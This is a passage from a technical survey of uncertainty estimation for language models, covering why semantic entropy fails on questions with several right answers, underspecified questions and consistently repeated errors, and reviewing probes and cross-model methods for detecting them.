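The assumption that a model will repeat an answer it knows can fail when a question has several right answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two questions about diabetes. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one right answer, insulin. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several, including metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors, and some are more likely than others. A model that knows them all could therefore have high semantic entropy.

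**Aleatoric uncertainty** arises when a question has several right answers. **Epistemic uncertainty** comes from gaps in the model's knowledge and would disappear if those gaps were filled. To decide whether to trust an answer, a user needs to know how much of the uncertainty is epistemic, but the entropy of the model's answers can reflect either kind.

Some questions have several possible answers only because the person asking left something out. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, give the example "Who won the race?", which has a single answer once the user names the race. The spread of answers to such a question is irreducible only if the model must answer without asking for clarification. The theory of Tomov and colleagues concerns questions that would still have several answers after any clarification.

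### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Let p* be the true distribution over the possible answers to a question, grouped by meaning, and let p be the model's distribution. Tomov and colleagues define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into two parts:

−Σ p*(y) ln p(y) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p).

The left side is the model's average surprisal at the true answers. H(p*), the entropy of the true answers, is the aleatoric uncertainty and does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p*‖p) = Σ p*(y) ln(p*(y)/p(y)), is the epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one and large when the model gives a right answer far too little probability.

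Suppose metformin is the right answer 70% of the time and sulfonylureas 30%, while the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The aleatoric uncertainty is 0.611 nats and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.154, for a total of 0.765. The entropy of the model's own answers, H(p), is 0.325, which matches none of these values. H(p) does not appear in the equation, so it can be a proxy for epistemic uncertainty only if some further fact relates the two.

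### When one answer is right

If a question has exactly one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is −ln p(right answer). Tomov and colleagues prove two theorems for this case.

High entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because a model that spreads its probability widely cannot give much of it to any single answer, including the right one. With three possible answers, for example, the distribution (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has an entropy of 1.04 nats, and no distribution with that much entropy gives any answer more than 0.5. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore at least −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats.

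Low entropy carries no such guarantee, because the model may have put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer. The other theorem limits how often this can happen. Take all questions on which the model's entropy is at most some threshold, and let γ be the lowest probability that the top answer can have at that threshold. The share of these questions with epistemic uncertainty of at most −ln γ is at least

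1 − L / (−ln(1 − γ) × P),

where L is the model's average surprisal at the right answer over all questions and P is the share of questions below the threshold. The reasoning is that every confident error is expensive. At a threshold of 0.199 nats, γ is 0.95, so a wrong top answer leaves the right one with at most 0.05 and costs at least 3 nats. A model with a low average cannot make many such errors. If L is 0.3 and P is 0.8, at least 87% of the confident answers have epistemic uncertainty of no more than 0.051. If L is 1.2, the guaranteed share drops to 50%, and at 2.4 nothing remains of it.

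This second guarantee is limited because computing L requires questions with known answers. The bound therefore adds little beyond how rarely the model was confidently wrong on those questions, and it guarantees nothing about other kinds of questions.

Both theorems extend to ensembles, in which several models answer the same question. The usual score for an ensemble is mutual information, the entropy of the models' averaged distribution minus the average entropy of their individual distributions. It is high when each model is confident but the models disagree. Since it cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged distribution, high mutual information also guarantees high epistemic uncertainty when one answer is right.

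### When several answers may be right

When a question can have several right answers, entropy no longer reliably indicates epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any model distribution p over K answers, there is a possible truth under which the epistemic uncertainty is zero and another under which it is at least ln K. If the truth equals p, the divergence between them is zero. If the only right answer is the one the model considers least likely, the divergence is −ln of that answer's probability. That probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least ln K. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so every score computed from it, including entropy and the number of distinct meanings, is also the same.

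The table gives the epistemic uncertainty in nats for two models choosing between answers A and B.

| Probabilities of A and B | Entropy | If only A is right | If only B is right | If both are equally right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.614 |

In the last column, the model with the lower entropy has the higher epistemic uncertainty. If a user knows that A and B are equally right, low entropy is the warning sign. Tomov and colleagues make a similar point in an appendix, where they note that if the true distribution is known to be uniform, the epistemic uncertainty can be calculated exactly from p. The difficulty is therefore that nobody knows in advance how much the right answers vary, rather than the variation itself.

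Mutual information fails in the same way. Suppose one model always answers A and another always answers B. Their mutual information is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two answers, but if A and B are equally right, the average of the two models is exactly correct and its epistemic uncertainty is zero. This example is less damaging than the one for entropy, because each model on its own is badly wrong about the spread of answers and their disagreement reveals this. It counts as a false alarm only because epistemic uncertainty is defined by the error of the average.

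The proposition is also a worst-case result. It allows any possible truth, including ones that rarely occur, so entropy might still be useful on the mix of questions people actually ask.

### Tests on questions with several right answers

Checking this requires questions for which the distribution of right answers is known. Tomov and colleagues made two such datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, from the existing question sets MAQA and AmbigQA. They used the frequency of each fact in text as a stand-in for p*, in four steps:

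1. GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question to ask for a single answer, such as "one essential component of the fire triangle".
2. A search of 65 million passages from English Wikipedia found those that contained both a keyword from the question and a candidate answer.
3. Gemma 3 12B checked whether each passage really stated the fact.
4. The share of confirmed passages for each answer became its probability.

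For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29 and an entropy of 1.1 nats. Dropping questions with an answer that never appeared left 468 questions in MAQA* and 2,553 in AmbigQA*. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

Frequency in Wikipedia is a debatable standard of truth. The measure also counts a lack of variety as a lack of knowledge. A model that knows all three components but always answers "heat" would have an epistemic uncertainty of about 1.9 nats, using the probability of 0.01 that Tomov and colleagues assign to answers missing from the samples. This matters most for instruction-tuned models, whose entropy was zero on most questions, so the results for base models are easier to interpret.

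The next table gives the results for three base models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. The score is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimate also has the higher epistemic uncertainty, so guessing would score 0.5. TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer, is the comparison.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: semantic entropy | 0.80–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.61–0.67 |
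| Ensemble: mutual information of the three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Internal representations: small neural network on hidden states | 0.69–0.73 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

On MAQA*, semantic entropy and mutual information perform close to chance. They are weakly informative on AmbigQA*, where the right answers vary less (average entropy is 0.64 nats, compared with 1.11 on MAQA*). On the most ambiguous questions, the consistency and ensemble scores rank questions backwards, as in the last column of the example with answers A and B.

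Performance fell less for the networks trained on hidden states, but it also started lower. The theorems do not cover these networks, and MAQA* provides only a few hundred training examples, so a probe trained on more data might do better.

The problem was worse in larger models. Between the 1-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the score of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues argue that small models often don't know any of the answers, so their scattered guesses do indicate ignorance, while a larger model is more likely to vary its answers because it knows several right ones.

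One earlier result seems to contradict these findings. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, note that entropy and consistency were robust on questions with several answers in the original MAQA experiments. But Tomov and colleagues point out that those experiments asked the model to list all the answers at once. A model that knows all the answers can give the same list every time, so the full list becomes the single right answer.

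### When the question leaves something out

Uncertainty scores tend to be higher when a question has several right answers. They can be too low when a question is underspecified, because a model may settle on one reading and answer it confidently. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacks information needed to answer it. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and human annotators checked and edited them.

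The researchers tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models and scored each measure by how much accuracy improves when a user discards the most uncertain answers. A score of 0 is no better than discarding at random, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.589 on questions with one answer and 0.429 on questions with several, but the change varied widely between models. The score rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.611 to 0.640, and hardly changed for Qwen 2.5 14B. The averages imply that it fell from about 0.60 to 0.25 for the two strongest models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. Those models made only 83 and 44 errors on the 539 questions with several answers, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the direction agrees with the results for Gemma.

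Scores based on the probability of a single response have a similar weakness. If a model spreads its probability evenly over four right answers, whichever one it gives has a surprisal of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. The surprisal rises with the number of right answers, even though the model puts no probability on wrong ones.

Uncertainty scores were lower on the underspecified questions than on wrong answers to clear questions. A threshold set to catch wrong answers would therefore miss many answers to underspecified questions, even though the model could not have known what the user meant. The models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time, and three of the five never did. However, the prompt told them to provide only an answer in one sentence, so this is weak evidence about how they would behave in a normal conversation. The instruction is a less likely explanation for the low uncertainty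 scores, because a model forced to answer could still have interpreted the question differently in different samples.

### Clarifying the question

A natural response is to clarify the question first and see how much the answers still vary. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a language model write several clarifications of a question. They add each one to the question, sample answers to each version and pool the results. The entropy of the pooled answers then equals

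the mutual information between answer and clarification + the average entropy of the answers after clarification.

The question "Who is the president of this country?" could be clarified as asking about the United States or about France. If the model always gives one name for the United States and another for France, the pooled entropy is 0.693 nats, all of it from the ambiguity. The pooled entropy is the same if the model guesses evenly between those two names for both countries, but then none of it comes from the ambiguity.

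Hou and colleagues used the mutual information to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones in a set of 200 AmbigQA questions. GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. The AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. The first figure rose to 0.898 when the clarifications came from the dataset's annotators, so the main difficulty was finding the ambiguity. Stronger models have not removed this difficulty. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AmbigQA with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *From Answers to Interpretations* and measured an AUROC of 0.720.

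Hou and colleagues treat the entropy left after clarification as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, assuming that ambiguity in the question is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. The question about type 2 diabetes violates this assumption, because even a perfectly clear version has several right answers. Vashurin and colleagues show that in such cases the remaining entropy stays above zero even for a model with perfect knowledge.

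They propose splitting total uncertainty into three parts instead. Specification uncertainty is how much the best possible prediction is expected to improve once the user's meaning is known. Residual aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the right answers that remains after that. Epistemic uncertainty is the extra loss from using an imperfect model, which they estimate from disagreement between versions of the model. Specification uncertainty calls for a clarifying question, epistemic uncertainty for a better model, and residual uncertainty for abstention if the spread is unacceptable.

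For the smaller of two Gemma models, specification uncertainty detected underspecified questions with an AUROC of 0.78 on a set of deliberately damaged questions and 0.66 on AmbigQA, compared with 0.74 and 0.52 for total entropy. But residual aleatoric uncertainty, which by definition does not depend on what the model knows, was the component that best detected wrong answers on familiar kinds of data. This is probably because the true distributions are unknown, so the estimates use the models' own distributions instead. If every version of a model guesses evenly among the same answers to a clear question, their distributions match, and the estimate counts their shared ignorance as aleatoric.

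A system that only has to decide whether to ask for clarification doesn't need the full decomposition. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the hidden states of four models to distinguish clear medical questions from vague ones. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 across three test sets, while semantic entropy scored between 0.45 and 0.62. When the probe flagged a question as vague, they replaced it with the clear original, as if the user had supplied the missing details. This raised answer accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on average.

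These results probably overstate how well the probe would work in practice. A language model wrote the vague questions by rewriting clear ones, so the probe may partly have learned to recognize the rewriter's style. On the naturally occurring ambiguities in AmbigQA, Staliūnaitė and colleagues' trained classifiers reached only 0.69 to 0.73. The accuracy test also used only vague questions, so a system that always asked for clarification would have done at least as well.

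### Counting interpretations instead of answers

Clarification ensembling measures ambiguity from the model's answers, so gaps in the model's knowledge can distort the result. Nahum and colleagues describe two ways this happens. A model that knows only one version of an event may give the same answer under every reading, which hides the ambiguity. A model may also give different answers to two clarifications that differ only in wording, which makes a question look ambiguous when it isn't.

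An alternative is to measure entropy over interpretations of the question instead of over answers. A language model writes clarifications of the question, groups those that express the same interpretation, and can also estimate how likely each interpretation is. For instance, "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" could refer to American, Canadian or Australian money, but the American reading is usually the most likely and gets the most weight.

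When all methods used the same clarifications, the version with estimated likelihoods detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.633, against 0.609 for the best answer-based method. The gain came mainly from questions about databases and images. On AmbigQA, the best versions of the two approaches were practically equal, at 0.670 and 0.667. The new approach improved efficiency more clearly than accuracy, generating between 4 and 26 times fewer tokens. It also reduced the correlation between the estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in 62% of the settings tested, which supports the claim that the model's ignorance had been affecting the answer-based ambiguity scores.

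The type 2 diabetes question has one interpretation, so Nahum and colleagues' method gives it a score of zero no matter how many medications are correct. They explicitly exclude such questions and do not estimate epistemic uncertainty. A system can use their method to decide when to ask the user what they meant, but not to determine whether the model knows the answer.

### Using more than the answer distribution

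The impossibility result applies only to scores computed from p alone, so it does not rule out methods that use other information, such as how the model reacts to new evidence. Someone who knows that a coin is fair will not change their estimate after seeing one toss, while someone who knows nothing about the coin might. Iterative prompting applies this idea by putting a possible answer into the prompt and measuring how much the model's later answers depend on it. It was designed for questions with several right answers, yet in tests by Tomov and colleagues it scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA* for the three base models. They attribute this to unrealistic assumptions about how models respond to misleading context.

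*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) instead estimates epistemic uncertainty from the gradient, which measures how much the prediction would change if the model's parameters changed slightly, and takes aleatoric uncertainty from the output. The full calculation would also require knowing how uncertain each parameter is and how those uncertainties are related. The method assumes that all parameters are equally uncertain and independent, so only the size of the gradient matters. It therefore needs just one forward and one backward pass and no sampling, but how well the estimate predicts correct answers varies between benchmarks.

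Staliūnaitė and colleagues add a prediction of whether the question is ambiguous to the existing scores. An error predictor can then rely on entropy for clear questions and discount it for ambiguous ones. For example, a model asked how many levels Pac-Man has might answer 256 (the total) or 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising). The model's answer was acceptable, but a predictor using only semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% chance of error, while the combined predictor estimated a chance near zero.

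For Qwen3 14B on AmbigQA, adding predicted ambiguity raised the score of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513, on the scale Goloburda and colleagues used. Adding human labels of ambiguity raised it only to 0.471. The predicted signal probably contains other information about errors, because the human labels should have helped at least as much if ambiguity alone explained the gain. When the error predictor already used six uncertainty scores, adding predicted ambiguity improved the result only from 0.555 to 0.571.

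## Wrong answers that a model gives consistently

If a model gives the same wrong answer on every sample, its answers form a single group and their semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if the model always gave the right answer. This is consistent with the theorem on low entropy, which limits confident errors only for models with low average surprisal at the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues did not design their method to catch such errors, so its usefulness depends on how common these errors are.

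Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same as the model's most likely answer. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

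The team then tested several detectors on each kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs across both datasets and four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The probes are small neural networks trained to predict errors.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
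| p(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Tan and colleagues selected the errors in the last column because the model's samples agreed, so semantic entropy was bound to fail there. The drop in the other rows is more informative, because those methods do not compare samples and still had more trouble telling repeated errors from right answers.

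### False beliefs and errors despite knowledge

The simplest cause of a repeated error is a false belief learned in training. A base model learns popular mistakes from its training text along with facts, but its answers may still vary. In an example from *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), sampled answers about what Paul Revere said during his midnight ride split between "The British are coming!", a popular misquotation, and "The Regulars are coming out", the historical version. A misconception produces zero entropy only if the model has learned one version much more strongly than the others.

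A model can also give a wrong answer confidently even though it knows the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for these cases in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly six times out of six, then kept the known questions that it got wrong under a different prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

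The models made such errors on 3% to 14% of the questions classified as known. To check that the models had the relevant knowledge, the researchers used steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states to push it towards truthful answers. Steering cannot supply missing facts, so it should help mainly on known questions. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% on unknown ones. The difference supports the classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

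Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions fell on the certain side of the threshold. An earlier study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), used two other prompts and found 10% to 40%.

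These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers. Under the most natural prompts in *HACK*, the models got 4% to 11% of known questions wrong, so the confident errors make up roughly 0.3% to 5% of known questions. Different prompts caused different errors, so rewording a question might expose some mistakes that resampling the same prompt would miss. But the confident errors recurred across prompts more often than other errors.

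### Homogenization after preference tuning

Preference tuning can make a model give the same answer across samples, whether or not that answer is right. Liu calls this **response homogenization**. Researchers have mostly studied it as a loss of creative variety, but it also removes the differences between samples that semantic entropy measures.

Liu sampled ten answers from Qwen3-14B, a tuned model, to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one group for 40% of the questions when Liu grouped them by shared pairs of letters, and for 79% when Liu grouped them by embedding similarity. On the questions in that first 40%, semantic entropy is always zero, so its AUROC is 0.500 by definition. Token entropy, computed from a single response, had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions. Over all 790 questions, the AUROC was 0.599 for token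 entropy and 0.548 and 0.542 for the two versions of semantic entropy.

To find out where the uniformity came from, Liu compared models at different stages of training on the first 200 questions, using the letter-pair method:

| Model and stage | Questions with one group | Mean number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
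| after fine-tuning on example responses | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| after DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| after fine-tuning on example responses | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| after DPO and RLVR (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The two Qwen rows are good evidence that tuning can greatly reduce variety. Liu attributes the loss mainly to DPO, but the other rows support that only weakly. From Mistral to Zephyr, fine-tuning on example responses reduced the average number of groups by 0.65, and DPO reduced it by another 0.62. The rise from 1.5% to 4.0% amounts to only five questions. Qwen3-14B shows by far the largest effect, but its developers have not published a version from between the two stages, so the comparison cannot show which stage was responsible.

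The effect also depends on the training recipe. Tulu 3 used a broader set of preference data than Zephyr and added RLVR, and its answers were almost as varied as its base model's. Among other tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B gave answers that all fell into a single group on 5.5% of questions, and Mistral 7B Instruct did so on 1.0%.

Liu argues that token entropy performs better because tuning suppresses differences between responses more than uncertainty about individual tokens, but the data from the Zephyr series don't show this pattern. Average token entropy fell by 34%, from 1.175 nats in the base model to 0.776 after DPO, while semantic entropy fell by only 13%, from 2.170 to 1.897. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the base model's semantic entropy was already close to the ceiling of 2.30 nats for ten samples.

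The headline percentages depend heavily on how Liu measured them. The main experiment cut answers off after 40 tokens. In a test on 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group from 32% to 8%. The embedding results are even less certain. For Mistral 7B Instruct, two embedding models found a single group of answers for 78% and 92% of 50 questions, while grouping by letter pairs gave 1.0% on a larger set. The numbers of groups that the two embedding models found per question were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Because the two models disagree about which questions are homogenized, their high rates are poor evidence that either measures homogenization well, although Liu treats them as confirmation.

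Grouping by two-way entailment put all the answers in a single group for only 6% to 9% of 200 questions, yet semantic entropy still had an AUROC of just 0.50 to 0.51. Most questions therefore had answers that differed by this method, but the differences did not indicate errors. Entailment may have split paraphrases into separate groups, which is the explanation Liu favours, or the model may have varied its wrong answers no more than its right ones. For Mistral 7B Instruct, which had kept most of its variety, the AUROC was 0.639 with answers of up to 200 tokens. This fits Liu's explanation, although both the model and the answer length had changed.

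Liu tested only open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter in nearly all the experiments. The signal that remains in token entropy is also weak. Its AUROC of 0.603 is not far above guessing, and in another of Liu's experiments the AUROC was 0.490 for Qwen3-14B on the full set of questions. Larger models also make consistent errors, as Pawar and colleagues found for GPT-5.4, but their study does not show whether preference tuning caused them.

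Token entropy seemed more useful on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where its highest value in a response detected errors with an AUROC of 0.724. Response length did better, with an AUROC of 0.849, and adding entropy to length improved this by only 0.002. When Liu kept only the half of the answers with the lowest entropy, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 93.2%, but keeping the shortest half raised it to 96.0%. Entropy's advantage is that it gives some information about errors on both kinds of task, whereas length was close to useless on TruthfulQA.

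### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Writing out reasoning before answering can also make errors more uniform. Althoubi (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be turned on and off. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so differences in training cannot explain the result.

Althoubi sampled eight answers to each problem and measured the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If n of the answers are wrong and n(a) of them give the particular wrong answer a, this probability is

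C = Σ n(a)(n(a) − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose that of five wrong answers, three are 12 and two are 15. Then C = (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. When more of the wrong answers match, their answer-level entropy tends to be lower.

Reasoning raised this probability for both models on all five benchmarks, by a median of 0.133. A model that reasons gets fewer problems wrong, and the problems it still gets wrong may be of a different kind, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. The probability still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124.

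Reasoning still improved the models overall, cutting the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct from 37% to 14%. It therefore leaves fewer errors to detect, but disagreement between samples is less useful for detecting those that remain. Reasoning can also change what other confidence scores indicate. For the smaller model, a high probability for the final answer went from being a sign of correctness to a sign of error when reasoning was turned on.

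### False claims that follow other false claims

A model writing a long response continues from its own earlier claims, so after one false claim it may confidently produce others that fit it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested whether semantic entropy detects these later errors. The test used long responses from four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and claims that web searches had failed to support.

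| Model | Semantic entropy, first false claim | Semantic entropy, false claims directly after another | Number of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 and 4,588 |
| 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 and 2,754 |
| 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 and 2,110 |
| 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 and 1,448 |

Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later false claims, even though there were almost four times as many of them. These results don't fully support Chakrabarti's description of the detector as blind to these errors, because the scores are lower but not zero, and the table compares false claims only with other false claims. If true claims late in a response also have lower entropy, the detector might still rank true and false claims correctly.

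Chakrabarti also compared the models' token probabilities with those of a stronger model, Qwen3-14B. At the first false claim, each model's token entropy and its disagreement with the stronger model both rose sharply. The disagreement took three to five tokens to fall by half, but the entropy did so in less than one token, a spike so brief that an average hides it.

### Confident failures in code

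Programs offer a clearer test because running them shows whether they work. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of short programming tasks. They computed 17 uncertainty scores for each program. These included token entropy and several measures of how much sampled programs differ, but not semantic entropy.

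The best method for each combination of model and task set had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, and the best method varied between combinations. Average token entropy scored between 0.52 and 0.64. Most of the tokens in a program follow from its syntax or from earlier choices, so a model can be confident about nearly all of them and still get the logic wrong. In one task that required comparing every pair of elements in a list, a program that compared only neighbouring elements had about the same average token confidence as one that worked.

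On BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 tasks, selecting the programs a model was most confident in could lower accuracy. CodeLlama solved 6.5% of the tasks and Qwen2.5-Coder solved 8.2%. When Rathnasuriya and Yang kept only the 10% of each model's programs with the highest average confidence, none passed. Selecting by low entropy gave the same result. For the other two models, both kinds of selection raised accuracy modestly.

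The researchers also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two models. Tuning made both models more certain about programs that failed. For OpenCoder, the average token entropy of failing programs fell from 0.475 to 0.240, but the entropy of passing programs fell by a similar amount, so entropy still barely separated the two. For DeepSeek-Coder, the AUROC of entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.57. A model can therefore become more certain of its errors while its entropy becomes slightly better at detecting them, because detection depends on the difference in entropy between right and wrong outputs, not on the overall level of entropy.

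### Whether these methods are only clustering

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the problem is built into most uncertainty methods for language models. In their view, these methods are forms of unsupervised clustering, which sorts data into groups without any labels to show whether the groups are right. They make the case for three kinds of method:

- Semantic entropy sorts answers into groups by meaning.
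- Graph methods connect similar answers and estimate from the connections how many distinct meanings there are.
- p(True) tests whether an answer falls in a region of the model's hidden states that it associates with confidence.

All three depend only on the model and its outputs, so they can fail to distinguish a wrong answer that the model gives consistently from a consistent correct one. Chen and colleagues exempt token entropy, ensembles of separately trained models, and classifiers trained on correct and incorrect answers from this criticism.

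The argument is exactly right for semantic entropy, plausible for the graph methods, and weaker for p(True). The evidence for p(True) is a plot in which hidden states with high and low p(True) form separate clusters, but some separation is expected because a model computes p(True) from its hidden states. p(True) also did better than semantic entropy on self-consistent errors in seven of the eight comparisons by Tan and colleagues.

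Chen and colleagues also show that the methods disagree. For Qwen2.5-32B on a set of science questions, they compared the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. The overlap between any two of these sets (shared questions divided by questions in either set) was between 0.08 and 0.22, so at most one method could be identifying the most uncertain questions accurately.

Consistency does predict correctness in many experiments, including those of Farquhar and colleagues. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course sampled from three GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question. The rank correlation between the samples' agreement and the correctness of the majority answer was between 0.20 and 0.59 in all twelve settings.

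Chen and colleagues reply that such averages come mostly from easy cases, in which the model is wrong and also unsure. Ding's results also support this reply. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. When the samples of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed that much on the same questions, the majority answer was wrong in 36% of cases. The participants did not record which versions of the models they used, but Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more than the smaller model's, while the two models were equally accurate.

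A short calculation reconciles the two sides. An AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so if a share s of a model's errors is self-consistent, then

overall AUROC = s × (AUROC on self-consistent errors) + (1 − s) × (AUROC on the other errors),

as long as both use the same set of right answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, Tan and colleagues measured 0.46 and 0.88. With those values, the overall AUROC is 0.80 if a fifth of the errors are self-consistent, 0.67 if half are, and 0.54 if four fifths are. The same method can therefore look good or useless depending on the mix of errors.

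If larger models mainly eliminate errors that vary between samples, semantic entropy should become less useful as models improve. The weak results for GPT-5.4 fit this prediction. The TriviaQA results from Tomov and colleagues do not, because semantic entropy scored higher on larger models. However, their score measured how well it ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty, not how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

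Chen and colleagues recommend a stricter test, which measures how many errors a method catches when it raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. This would suit applications in which a single confident error could do serious harm. Under this test, semantic entropy would catch no errors that have zero entropy, but it could still help decide which answers a person should review first.

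### Detecting consistent errors

Classifiers trained on a model's hidden states, called probes, have the best experimental support for detecting these errors. Tan and colleagues found that probes were the most accurate of the methods that use only the model itself. Their AUROCs on self-consistent errors were 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Simhi and colleagues compared ways of deciding when a model should decline to answer. Methods based on certainty performed well overall but much worse on errors the model made confidently despite knowing the correct answer. A linear probe did only slightly worse on these errors, and training it on more examples of them improved it by 1% to 5%.

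Probes can also find false details within long texts. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes on responses from Qwen2.5-7B in which annotators had marked invented names and other details. On three test sets, the probes had AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96, while token entropy had 0.47 to 0.51.

These probes require labelled examples and access to the model's hidden states, which most commercial models don't provide. Their accuracy on self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when Tan and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on the other. More fundamentally, a probe may detect that an answer contradicts something the model has learned, but if the model has learned only the false version, its hidden states may contain no sign of the error.

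A second model can help detect these errors if it makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Simhi and colleagues likewise found that models share few of the errors they make despite knowing the answer. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each answer, trained another probe on that model's hidden states, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

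Part of the improvement comes from using a stronger model. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the original probe scored 0.825. Adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised this to between 0.836 and 0.845, so even a smaller model provided some new information. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the score was 0.869, but the best combination did not use the original probe. A user who can run the larger model might get better results by using it to answer the question.

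Some methods also compare models without training a probe. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes having a second model read the answer and treating high surprisal as a warning of error. Like any comparison between models, this fails when both have learned the same falsehood. Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, at least for the two smaller pairs of models. Agreement between models is therefore not independent confirmation, though it is better evidence than agreement between samples from one model.

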